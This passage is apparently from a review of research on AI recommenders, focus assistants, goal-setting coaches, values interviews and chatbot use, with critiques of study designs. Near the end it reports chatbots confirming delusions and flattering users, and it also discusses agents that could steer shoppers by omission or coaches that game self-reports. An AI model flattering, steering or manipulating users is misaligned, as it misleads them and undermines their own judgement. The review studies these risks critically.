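
Here $v$ predicts how satisfied the user would be with the item, given what she asked for, and $w$ sets how much the request counts. Because a large language model would be too slow to judge every film for every request, the researchers had one make 220,000 judgements in advance and trained a faster model to imitate them. In their experiments, they combined the rankings from the two terms instead of the raw scores because this worked better.

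The weight $w$ determines how much a request changes the ranking. One of the requests Carroll and colleagues use as an example is "Never recommend me war movies". Suppose a war film has a base score of 0.9 and a request score of 0, while a comedy has 0.5 and 0.8. The war film still comes first whenever $w$ is below 0.5, so with a low weight, the request only makes war films appear slightly less often. Platforms usually choose weights by testing which ones perform best, and a platform that judged performance by engagement would have a reason to keep $w$ low. Letting users set the weight or filtering out items that fall below a threshold would help, and Carroll and colleagues mention both.

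The researchers tested the system on 19 people who use Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. The researchers balanced the order of the two sessions, which reduces the effect of people tiring or learning as they go.

| Outcome | With written requests | Filters only | q-value |
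|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.039 |
| Easy to express preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.038 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | 0.308 |
| Share of films already watched | 5% | 15% | 0.027 |

A q-value is a p-value adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers count a result as significant if its q-value is below 0.05. By that standard, written requests improved control and satisfaction.

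Carroll and colleagues also say that the requests did not reduce engagement, but with 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction. They measured engagement by how often people pressed "Interested", which is closer to adding a film to a queue than to watching it. If people treat written requests the way Quickflix customers treated their queues, they could be very pleased with the films listed but never watch them.

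Participants could also see which version had the new feature. The researchers found some of them through personal connections, and friends tend to rate generously. The comments are more specific than the ratings and so perhaps more convincing. One participant wrote a detailed request, then decided she didn't want to be given exactly what she wanted, and deliberately made it vaguer. She could do that because she wrote her requests in a text box, but a system that took her first request as her true preference would have served her worse.

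### Being reminded at the moment of distraction

A written request to a recommender doesn't help a user who opens a different site. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, tested an assistant that monitors the whole screen. The user types what she intends to do, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to clarify it. Every two seconds, a language model compares a screenshot with the intention and scores how far the user has strayed, from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, the assistant sends a message politely asking whether she would like to return to her task. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until she does, and then praises her.

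The user can dismiss any message, so the assistant never blocks anything. It has no list of worthwhile activities. If she says she intends to rest and watch YouTube, it treats her work messages as distractions.

Choi and colleagues recruited university students and job-seekers who reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. Of the 24 who started, 22 finished. Each used three programs in random order, for one week each: the assistant, a reminder that repeated the stated intention every 25 minutes, and a program that only recorded activity.

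| Outcome | Assistant | Simple reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off task, as judged by the language model | 10.4% | 16.6% | −5.8 points (−8.2 to −3.3) |
| Activity matched the intention (1–5) | 4.44 | 4.23 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Focus during the week (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.34 | 0.40 (−0.08 to 0.88) |
| Program supported intentions (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.56 | 0.19 (−0.23 to 0.61) |
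| Work went undisturbed (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.91 | −0.82 (−1.48 to −0.15) |

The differences come from a statistical model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, so they don't exactly match the differences between the averages. In an average session of about 46 minutes, the assistant reduced time off task from nearly eight minutes to about five. Choi and colleagues report the improvement in focus as significant, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

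Much of the benefit may come simply from stating an intention. The focus score was 2.90 with the program that only recorded activity, so the simple reminder accounts for about half of the assistant's improvement. In interviews, 17 of the 22 participants said that typing an intention helped them when they used the simple reminder.

The measure of time off task is weakened because the same model judged people's activity and sent them the messages. If it wrongly counted a useful activity as a distraction, people would learn to avoid it, and the score would improve even if they did no more of what they intended. The simple reminder also didn't ask clarifying questions, so the model probably had vaguer intentions to judge against. In the researchers' benchmark, the model made more mistakes without clarification. If those error rates applied here, a person who was really off task 10% of the time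 would appear to be off task about 11% of the time with the reminder and 10% with the assistant, which would explain only a small part of the difference.

Participants' own ratings also favour the assistant, but they correlate only weakly with the model's judgement (−0.2), so the two may measure different things. The researchers disguised the three programs with colour names, but participants knew that the study was about an AI agent for staying focused.

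The assistant's main drawback was that it interrupted people, and about half of the participants raised concerns about privacy. One participant felt uneasy when it told her not to get distracted while she was chatting with other people. Helping a friend in trouble is a good reason to give up an hour of study, but an assistant that compares the screen with the morning's plan can't distinguish this from idle chat unless the user explains. Users can mark the assistant's messages as incorrect, and the model takes these corrections into account for the rest of the day, but users can also do this when they are merely tempted by a distraction. Participants marked 50 messages as incorrect, and the researchers had no independent way to check which corrections were honest.

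### From a good session to a good year

None of these studies shows what would happen if a large platform ranked its feed by what users say they want and kept it that way for months. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), and examined how those values related to the posts that the algorithm amplified. They attribute the mismatch between feeds and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself. Values are a broader standard than a verdict on a single tweet and may be closer to what a person would endorse, but they are also easier to idealise, because saying that one values learning takes no effort. Like the earlier audit, this study examined existing feeds rather than giving people new ones.

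Guess and colleagues measured the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms over up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides. This is some reason not to assume that reactions to single tweets add up to lasting changes. But it is little evidence about whether a feed helps its users with their goals, which is a different outcome from political hostility.

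To test this directly, researchers would randomly give some users a feed based on their stated preferences and others the usual one. They would ask users what they wanted both before and after the trial, since users might approve of a feed because it had changed them, as the conspiracy theories changed Bob.

The phone experiment came closest to this, because it recorded what people did for about fifteen weeks and let them revise their limits throughout. But when people say they want to spend their time better, they usually have goals in mind that take much longer than fifteen weeks. For example, a student could stay on task in every session and decide two years later that she had been studying the wrong subject.

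## Trials of AI help in setting and pursuing goals

The intention assistant treated whatever a user typed as her goal. A coach can help earlier, while the user is still choosing a goal, and researchers have begun to test language models as coaches. They usually measure how well formed the goal is and how much progress the person makes toward it. Some also measure whether the goal is really the person's own.

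### Scoring whether a goal is one's own

Psychology's nearest measure of endorsement is *self-concordance*. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot, in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999), defined it as a goal's consistency with a person's developing interests and core values. They claimed that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, and so are more likely to attain them, and that attaining such goals improves their well-being more.

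Researchers calculate the score from four possible reasons for pursuing a goal. A study of patients' health goals, *Improving disease management of patients with inflammatory bowel disease*, gives typical wording. People rate how far they pursue the goal because somebody else wants them to (*external*), because they would feel ashamed, guilty or anxious if they didn't (*introjected*), because they really believe it is important (*identified*), and because of the fun it will provide (*intrinsic*). The score is

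$$(\text{intrinsic}+\text{identified})-(\text{introjected}+\text{external})$$

With ratings from 1 to 5, it runs from −8 to 8. Some invented ratings for Alice show how it behaves:

| Alice's goal | Important | Fun | Guilt | Somebody else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to cook with her son | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Keeping up with celebrity gossip, which she wishes bored her | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
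| Winning a promotion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tidying the garage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Giving up fast food | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

Alice endorses giving up fast food and would rather not care about gossip, but gossip scores higher because the formula counts enjoyment as much as belief in a goal's importance and subtracts points for her sister's nagging about her diet. The identified item, which measures that belief, is closer to endorsement on its own, but it doesn't measure whether she wants to have the goal, which is what Frankfurt would have asked.

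The formula also gives the promotion and the garage the same score, although she has every reason to pursue the promotion and almost no reason to tidy the garage. *When the Going Gets Tough*, a study of why people persist with difficult goals, avoids this by averaging the first two kinds of reason separately from the last two. The promotion then scores 5 on both averages, and the garage scores 1 on both.

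In a 2024 meta-analysis, Sezer, Riddell and colleagues found that people with more self-concordant goals tend to report more effort, attainment and well-being. These are associations, and may arise partly because people come to value goals that are going well.

### A coach, a questionnaire and no support

If a coach helps people find goals they value, those goals should be more self-concordant, and people should make more progress on them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested this explanation against another, *social accountability*, the feeling of having to answer to somebody for one's progress. They preregistered both explanations.

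The trial randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, to three groups. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month. The first group only entered their goals. The second group first answered written questions about their background, what energised them, their priorities and their constraints, and checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. The third group spent an average of 22 minutes talking to "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon covered similar topics and helped them word their goals.

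Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan". The researchers analysed data from the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| Measure | Coach | Questionnaire | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| Self-concordance when setting the goals (−8 to 8) | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.76 |
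| Feeling of accountability after two weeks (1–7) | 3.32 | 3.18 | 2.90 |
| Specificity of the goals (0–4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Goals unrelated to careers | 40% | 11% | 13% |

People with the coach reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress than people with no support (p = 0.016). The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was not significant, at 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.11 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval about −0.25 to 0.48 points). The coach could be modestly better than the questionnaire or slightly worse. If the true difference is as small as 0.08 standard deviations, a trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect it reliably.

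The results supported the accountability explanation but not the self-concordance one. Right after the first session, people with the coach felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable than people with the questionnaire, but their goals were no more self-concordant. The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in progress could be explained by accountability. The coach raised accountability by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire, and each extra point was associated with 0.29 points more progress, which gives $0.51\times0.29\approx0.15$. The confidence interval for this product runs from 0.04 to 0.31, so the true value is unlikely to be zero. The same calculation for self-concordance gives almost exactly zero.

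This is limited support for the accountability explanation. The estimate of 0.15 is part of a total difference of 0.11 that may itself be due to chance. In the comparison with no support, where the coach did make a difference, neither explanation accounted for a significant part of it. Also, only the first step of the calculation is based on random assignment. People who already meant to work hard may have felt more accountable for that reason, and they would have made more progress with or without that feeling.

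An exploratory analysis suggests that both the coach and the questionnaire helped partly by making people reflect in a structured way. If so, a good questionnaire alone may provide much of the benefit. After two weeks, the coach's users also no longer felt significantly more accountable than people who had filled in the questionnaire.

Dropout makes the comparison with the questionnaire harder to interpret. Of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, where the app made everyone spend at least 20 minutes. Those who stayed were probably more determined than average, which may have made the questionnaire look more effective than it was. In the group without support, 24 of the 105 members left no written goals on record, so it is unclear what they had in mind when they rated their progress.

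The coach may have helped people find their own goals even though the average score doesn't show it. It was instructed not to force career goals on people who cared more about something else, and 40% of its users' goals were about other matters, such as fitness or money. Users with at least one non-career goal had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals (2.39 against 1.37). But people weren't assigned to have non-career goals, and in the group without support, those who had them scored lower than those who didn't (1.09 against 1.94).

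Two weeks is also a short time over which to study career goals. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, but it had only 81 participants in three groups. With about 27 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, more than twice the career coach's advantage over no support.

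### Better goals that people want less

Psychologists commonly recommend setting specific goals, and chatbots are good at producing them. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in the United Kingdom each set a goal with one of five chatbots. The simplest presented two fixed questions. The most elaborate used a language model to guide people step by step, suggest examples and ask for anything missing, such as a date.

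Raters scored each goal for specificity and each plan for quality, both from 0 to 4. The best plans linked a definite cue to a definite action, such as "if it is seven on Tuesday evening, I will go to the pool". The elaborate chatbot raised average specificity from 2.15 to 3.62 and average plan quality from 0.85 to 3.24. Most of the improvement came from guidance and from feedback on what people had written. Adding suggested examples to the guidance made no detectable difference.

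However, people who used the elaborate chatbot reported a weaker intention to act (5.22 against 5.87). The paper also reports lower commitment, but its test of the overall effect on commitment was not significant. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so it is unknown whether those who used the elaborate chatbot went on to do less.

Schimpf and colleagues offer two main explanations. The chatbot may have made people feel less in control, or it may have made the effort more obvious. Someone who likes the idea of running a marathon may like it less once she has written down four training runs a week. In the second case, the chatbot has given her a more accurate view of the effort her goal takes, and her weaker intention could be an improvement.

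*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test of the loss of control because the machine writes the whole goal. The researchers recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions and had everyone write at least 100 words about their past year. They then taught half of them the SMART criteria, which require a goal to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and asked them to write three goals. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on what the person had written, and the person retyped them word for word.

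| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Effect of AI writing, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality, as rated by a language model (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 higher |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 lower |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 lower |
| Goal reflects what the person truly wants (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 lower |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 lower |
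| Goals acted on within two weeks (out of 3) | 1.95 | 1.43 | About 0.55 lower |

Human raters who scored 90 of the goals also found the AI-written ones much better. But among the 332 people who returned after two weeks, 73% of those with their own goals had taken a step towards at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals. People with their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

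Chi and colleagues conclude that people act less on AI-written goals because they feel less ownership of them. They found that ownership fell most among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help. The statistical support for ownership as the cause is weaker than the raw gap suggests. They estimate that ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, and the confidence interval for the effect through ownership (0.02 to 0.81) barely excludes zero.

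The design also let the content of the goals vary, along with who wrote them. Suppose a woman writes that she was ill for much of the year, stopped running and hardly saw her brother. The model might give her a running schedule when she wants to see her brother. She would then feel little ownership of the running goal because it is the wrong goal, whoever wrote it. The low ratings for "reflects what I truly want" fit this explanation as well as they fit the researchers' own. Differences in content could also explain part of the difference in action, since people who choose their own goals can choose things they are already doing.

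A further trial could separate the effect of who chooses a goal from the effect of who words it. Everyone would choose what their goals are about, and the model would word half of the goals. If people still neglected the goals the model had worded, the wording itself would matter. If they didn't, a coach could safely reword a goal after the person had chosen it.

Chi and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the person writes a first draft and the model suggests revisions, but they did not test it. The other trials give mixed evidence. In the chatbot experiment, people supplied their own goals, but the elaborate version still weakened their intentions. In the coaching trial, people developed their goals in conversation with the model, and their commitment did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

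### Students' accounts of a coach

Questionnaires with fixed answers can miss what people find useful in a coach. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave 30 undergraduates a coach for a week and asked them to describe it in their own words. GROW combines a chatbot with calendar reminders and a progress page. Students first say what matters to them in four areas of life, such as relationships and studies, and rate how closely their recent actions match it. The chatbot then refers to these values when it helps them set goals, and the progress page shows the gaps between their values and actions on a dartboard.

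Some students described the kind of accountability that the career-coach trial measured. One compared the chatbot to "a friend who keeps me in check". Several trusted it more when it remembered earlier conversations, such as when it asked how they were coping with exams. Others found it repetitive. One student said the dartboard had helped them adjust their priorities, which is close to what a designer would want from reflection on values. Another complained that the chatbot always agreed and should have asked more questions. A coach that agrees with every goal does little to help people find out whether they would still want those goals after thinking them over.

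These accounts suggest how a coach might help but don't establish that it did. The study had no comparison group, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that novelty or the academic calendar could explain any change. Students' well-being scores dipped slightly over the first four days, when they had to use GROW, and rose over the next four, when use was mostly optional and eight of the 30 stopped. If the coach were the main cause, scores would probably have risen while its use was required, although the benefit could have been delayed.

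Students can't observe what they would have done without the coach, and most people who take part in a goal-setting study will say something positive about setting goals. In the career-coach trial, 49% of the comments from people who had only typed in their goals were positive about the system's helpfulness, compared with 61% of those from people who used the coach. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

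### What a coach should earn points for

The choice among these measures would change what a coach learned to recommend. A coach trained on goal quality would favour the AI-written goals that people neglected. One trained on action would favour the goals that people wrote themselves, and in that experiment so would one trained on ownership. But in the career-coach trial, progress was almost unrelated to self-concordance (a correlation of −0.07), so training on those progress reports would have given a coach almost no extra reward for preferring goals that people valued over goals that they pursued out of guilt.

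That correlation might be higher over a longer period, as the meta-analysis suggests, and it may be low partly because people chose their own goals and so rarely had goals they didn't value at all. A coach that chose the goals could do worse. Suppose Alice's coach can propose one of three goals for the month, and that somebody knows how much she would value each on reflection:

| Goal | Chance that she attains it | Value to her if she does | Expected value |
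|---|---|---|---|
| Drink a glass of water every morning | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cook on three weeknights | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Run a marathon | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |

A coach that maximises attainment proposes the glass of water, while one that maximises expected value proposes cooking, even though Alice will fail at it half the time. Accountability can push her towards any goal on her list, much as the bonuses for writing assignments did, so it doesn't correct the first coach's choice.

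Nobody can simply look up the third column. Chi and colleagues suggest that designers ask users whether a goal feels like their own, and ask those who say no to revise it. This sensible check would have caught many of the goals the model wrote. It is less safe as a training reward, because it would give the coach an influence incentive. The coach could steer Alice into proposing the glass of water herself, and she would probably report that the idea was hers.

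Good coaching can score poorly on goal attainment even when people report their progress honestly. If the would-be runner sees her training schedule, realises that she wants to be fit but not to run marathons, and drops the goal, she will report no progress on it two weeks later.

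## Asking people for their values and observing chatbots in use

Asking the runner why she wanted to run a marathon could show whether she dropped the plan because she lost her nerve or because it was never what she wanted. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman designed an interview that asks for such reasons and had the language model GPT-4 conduct it, as they describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

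### An interview about attention

Klingefjord and colleagues record each value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where she sees attending to them as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and consider whether it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy would count as part of a value.

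The researchers recruited 500 Americans who represented the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4 asked participants what the chatbot should consider in its answer. People often reply with a rule or slogan, so GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the person attends to, and the person could edit the card. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder". One criterion from the interviews was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more experience.

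Questions about past choices could reveal values that a person's principles leave out. Huckleberry Finn believed he should hand Jim over, but when the chance came he acted instead on what he had noticed about Jim. An interviewer might learn more by asking what he was paying attention to at that moment than by asking what he believed. However, GPT-4 prompted people for times they had lived by a value, and Huck thought of that moment as a failure, so he probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

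### The moral graph

Different people's cards can conflict. To resolve these conflicts, Klingefjord and colleagues asked which of two values is *wiser* in a given context, rather than which is more popular. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B against something else that matters.

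The researchers collected these judgements by having GPT-4 write stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's. The *moral graph* consists of the cards and these arrows, and each arrow is labelled with a context such as "When advising someone in distress".

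To find the leading card in each context, they used PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a card that scores highly. Suppose participants judge "give full information" wiser than "offer comfort", and "help her work out what she needs to know" wiser than "give full information". With PageRank's usual settings, "offer comfort" scores 0.18, "give full information" 0.34 and "help her work out what she needs to know" 0.47. The two higher-scoring cards each receive one arrow, so a simple count would have tied them.

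The process took most people about 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The researchers see this as evidence that the graph can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. This is promising, but it concerns one value, which came up in only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations.

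The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Showing other people a story with the two values reversed would test this. If they also thought the character had become wiser, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's skill as a storyteller.

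Participants judged cards from other people's questions to be wise for their own question about as often as cards written for it (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values generalise, but the cards may also be vague enough to suit almost any question.

Even a sound graph would record what most people consider wiser, and Alice may disagree with them. An assistant could still use the graph to suggest a value she hadn't thought of, as long as it didn't assume she held it. The interview is more directly useful for helping her, although the researchers asked people how a chatbot should advise a stranger, not what they wanted for themselves.

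### What a thick model adds to a reward function

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later joined a larger group that included Tan Zhi-Xuan, and they extend Zhi-Xuan's criticism of preference-based methods. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for *thick models of value*, which are structured records of what people care about and why.

A reward function can record that Alice rates a salad at 5 and a burger at 2, but not why. If she puts her career before her friends, her preferences look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Plain text can include reasons, but it allows too many interpretations. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam from a chatbot instructed only to be helpful. That instruction is compatible with supplying the answers so that the student passes, refusing so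 that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers.

They describe four ways to add structure. The entries for Alice are invented:

| What the model adds | What it might record about Alice |
|---|---|
| A test of what counts as a value | Having the energy to play with her children is a value, and counting calories is only a means to it |
| A link to real situations | She came to care about this after a summer when she was too tired to play |
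| A check from several standpoints | It matters to her on holiday as well as at work |
| A standard for improvement | It replaced wanting to be thin, because it made clear what she had hoped to get from being thin |

A thick model could also record why someone changed. The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' examples of Derek the reluctant poet and Bob the conspiracy theorist didn't include this. But somebody would still have to judge which changes are improvements. By one standard Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value is better if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, and once Bob believed the conspiracy theory, he would say his new value met that standard.

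The test of what counts as a value also requires judgement. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, but Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his addiction. They criticise economists for relying on outside judgements about what counts as "full information", yet their own approach relies on such judgements too. It does make them explicit, so Alice could inspect her record and dispute it. They describe the work as largely theoretical so far, with few implementations.

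They also argue that changing the assistant alone won't be enough. A user's wish for connection becomes engagement in a recommender system, daily users in a company's reports and revenue in the market, and each step loses information about what she wanted. Among other things, they propose an intermediary that would negotiate for many customers at once and pay an AI company according to how much its product benefited those customers by their own values. That would give the company a reason to keep the information, if someone could measure the benefit in a way the company couldn't game.

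### Users who do not know yet

Interviews work best when people already have preferences to report. A first-time hiker who has never thought about boot tread can't tell an assistant how deep it should be. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models such people with CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences".

In CoPref, the user has a target item $x^*$ that would suit her, but she doesn't know everything that makes it suitable. Her *preference state* $S_t$ is the set of features about which she has formed a preference by turn $t$. A new feature enters this set only if the agent helps her in the right way:

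| Kind of feature | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The price of a jumper | A question |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | Examples to react to |
| Credence | Whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell | A technical explanation |

In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature was often easy for one person and hard for another.

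Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the target item, so she has to know enough to recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. The best of the five models reached 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books. None of the models gave technical explanations unprompted. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, so part of the problem was that it left out features the shopper hadn't considered.

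Each simulated shopper's target was the last item that a real customer had bought or had rated at least four stars out of five. CoShop therefore interprets revealed preferences generously, treating a customer's past choice as what she would want if she understood all the options.

### When teaching becomes steering

CoPref can't represent an agent that gives a user the wrong preference. The target fixes what she will want for every feature, so the agent can only help her discover it, and she never changes her mind afterward. The sweater study couldn't detect steering either, because it counted any stated preference as a success. If someone saw a picture of a roll neck and then wrote "roll neck", her answer counted whether she had learned something about her taste or just copied the picture.

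A real agent could steer a shopper without lying. Suppose one pair of boots fits the hiker's wide feet and another has a deeper tread. Once she understands both features, a good fit is worth 5 to her and a deep tread is worth 3, so she would buy the first pair. An agent that explains only tread will lead her to the second pair, and she can give a sensible reason for buying it.

The agent has taught her something, since she does prefer a deeper tread. It has also steered her if it left out fit to sell the second pair. A tester could check by telling her about fit afterwards and seeing whether she switches. No agent can explain everything in five turns, so a switch alone doesn't prove that the agent left out fit to make the sale. But if the omissions regularly favour the more profitable boots, the agent is steering its customers, whatever its designers intended.

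*AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark, includes shoppers with "triggered" preferences for niche options they would be unlikely to want unprompted. This is closer to how shopping changes people's wants. But agents score well by finding products that satisfy the shopper's preferences, so a good score wouldn't show that triggering a new preference benefited the shopper.

### Learning the value or the habit beside it

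An assistant also has to apply what it has learned to new situations. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. If she cares about the explanations, an assistant that recommends only family doctors has learned the wrong preference.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which lesson language models learn. They showed each model a user whose choices always combined a deep value with a shallow preference, such as one about writing style, and then separated the two:

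| Stage | One option | The other option | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language | The user always picks the first |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language | The model predicts the user's choice |

The deep values came from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Across more than 100,000 answers from nine models, the models followed the deep value 30% of the time. Chance would have given 50%, and every model scored below that. Telling the models to follow the deep value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

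The examples fit both explanations perfectly, so the results don't show that the models misunderstood the user. More such examples can't help, just as more fast-food orders couldn't show whether Alice was giving in to temptation, and the rate was about the same with five examples as with forty. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model favours when the evidence fits both. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction.

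The models' leaning towards style still matters, because one of the two possible mistakes is more serious than the other. An assistant that misjudges the formality of a message causes a little irritation, while one that wrongly assumes its user doesn't mind harming people could do serious damage. When both explanations fit, the assistant would do better to ask. The newest model in the test dates from April 2025, so current models may behave differently.

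The benchmark is also only loosely related to endorsement. Ashkinaze and colleagues explain deep values as what Frankfurt called second-order desires, but they took the values from a list and assigned them to imaginary users. For example, a real user might care little about tradition and badly want to become someone who writes formally.

### What happens in real conversations

None of these tests shows what people do with chatbots in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

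The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written for her.

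| Category | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

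Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users treated the chatbot as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were in distress. Some people asked the chatbot to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent the messages word for word. A few of them later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

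In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had acted or judged against their values, partly because the researchers identified these cases by looking for regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a different answer.

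If developers train chatbots on such ratings, they may be rewarding disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. They created 360 situations that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce several answers to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither encouraged them nor gave users much protection from them.

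The rates are rough. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which still allows confusion between "moderate" and "severe". If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice often don't return to say so. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low figures, and outsiders can't check them against the original conversations. However, the researchers published their classification instructions, so other companies could apply the same method to their own products.

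### Evidence from outside the company

Unlike usage records, experiments can show whether a chatbot's behaviour causes harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot that fully affirmed its users made them trust it more but less willing to repair their relationships. This fits the ratings on Claude.ai, because people may think well of advice that works against something they care about. However, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) points out that few studies have connected what a chatbot does turn by turn with how its users fare.

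Other researchers have found flattery at much higher rates in narrower samples. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. The logs came from a study of delusional spirals, so this figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots do this in ordinary conversations.

The rates also depend on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user for 20 turns and GPT-5 grades the replies of another. It found ChatGPT-5 much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, although GPT-5 may have given higher grades to replies in its own style.

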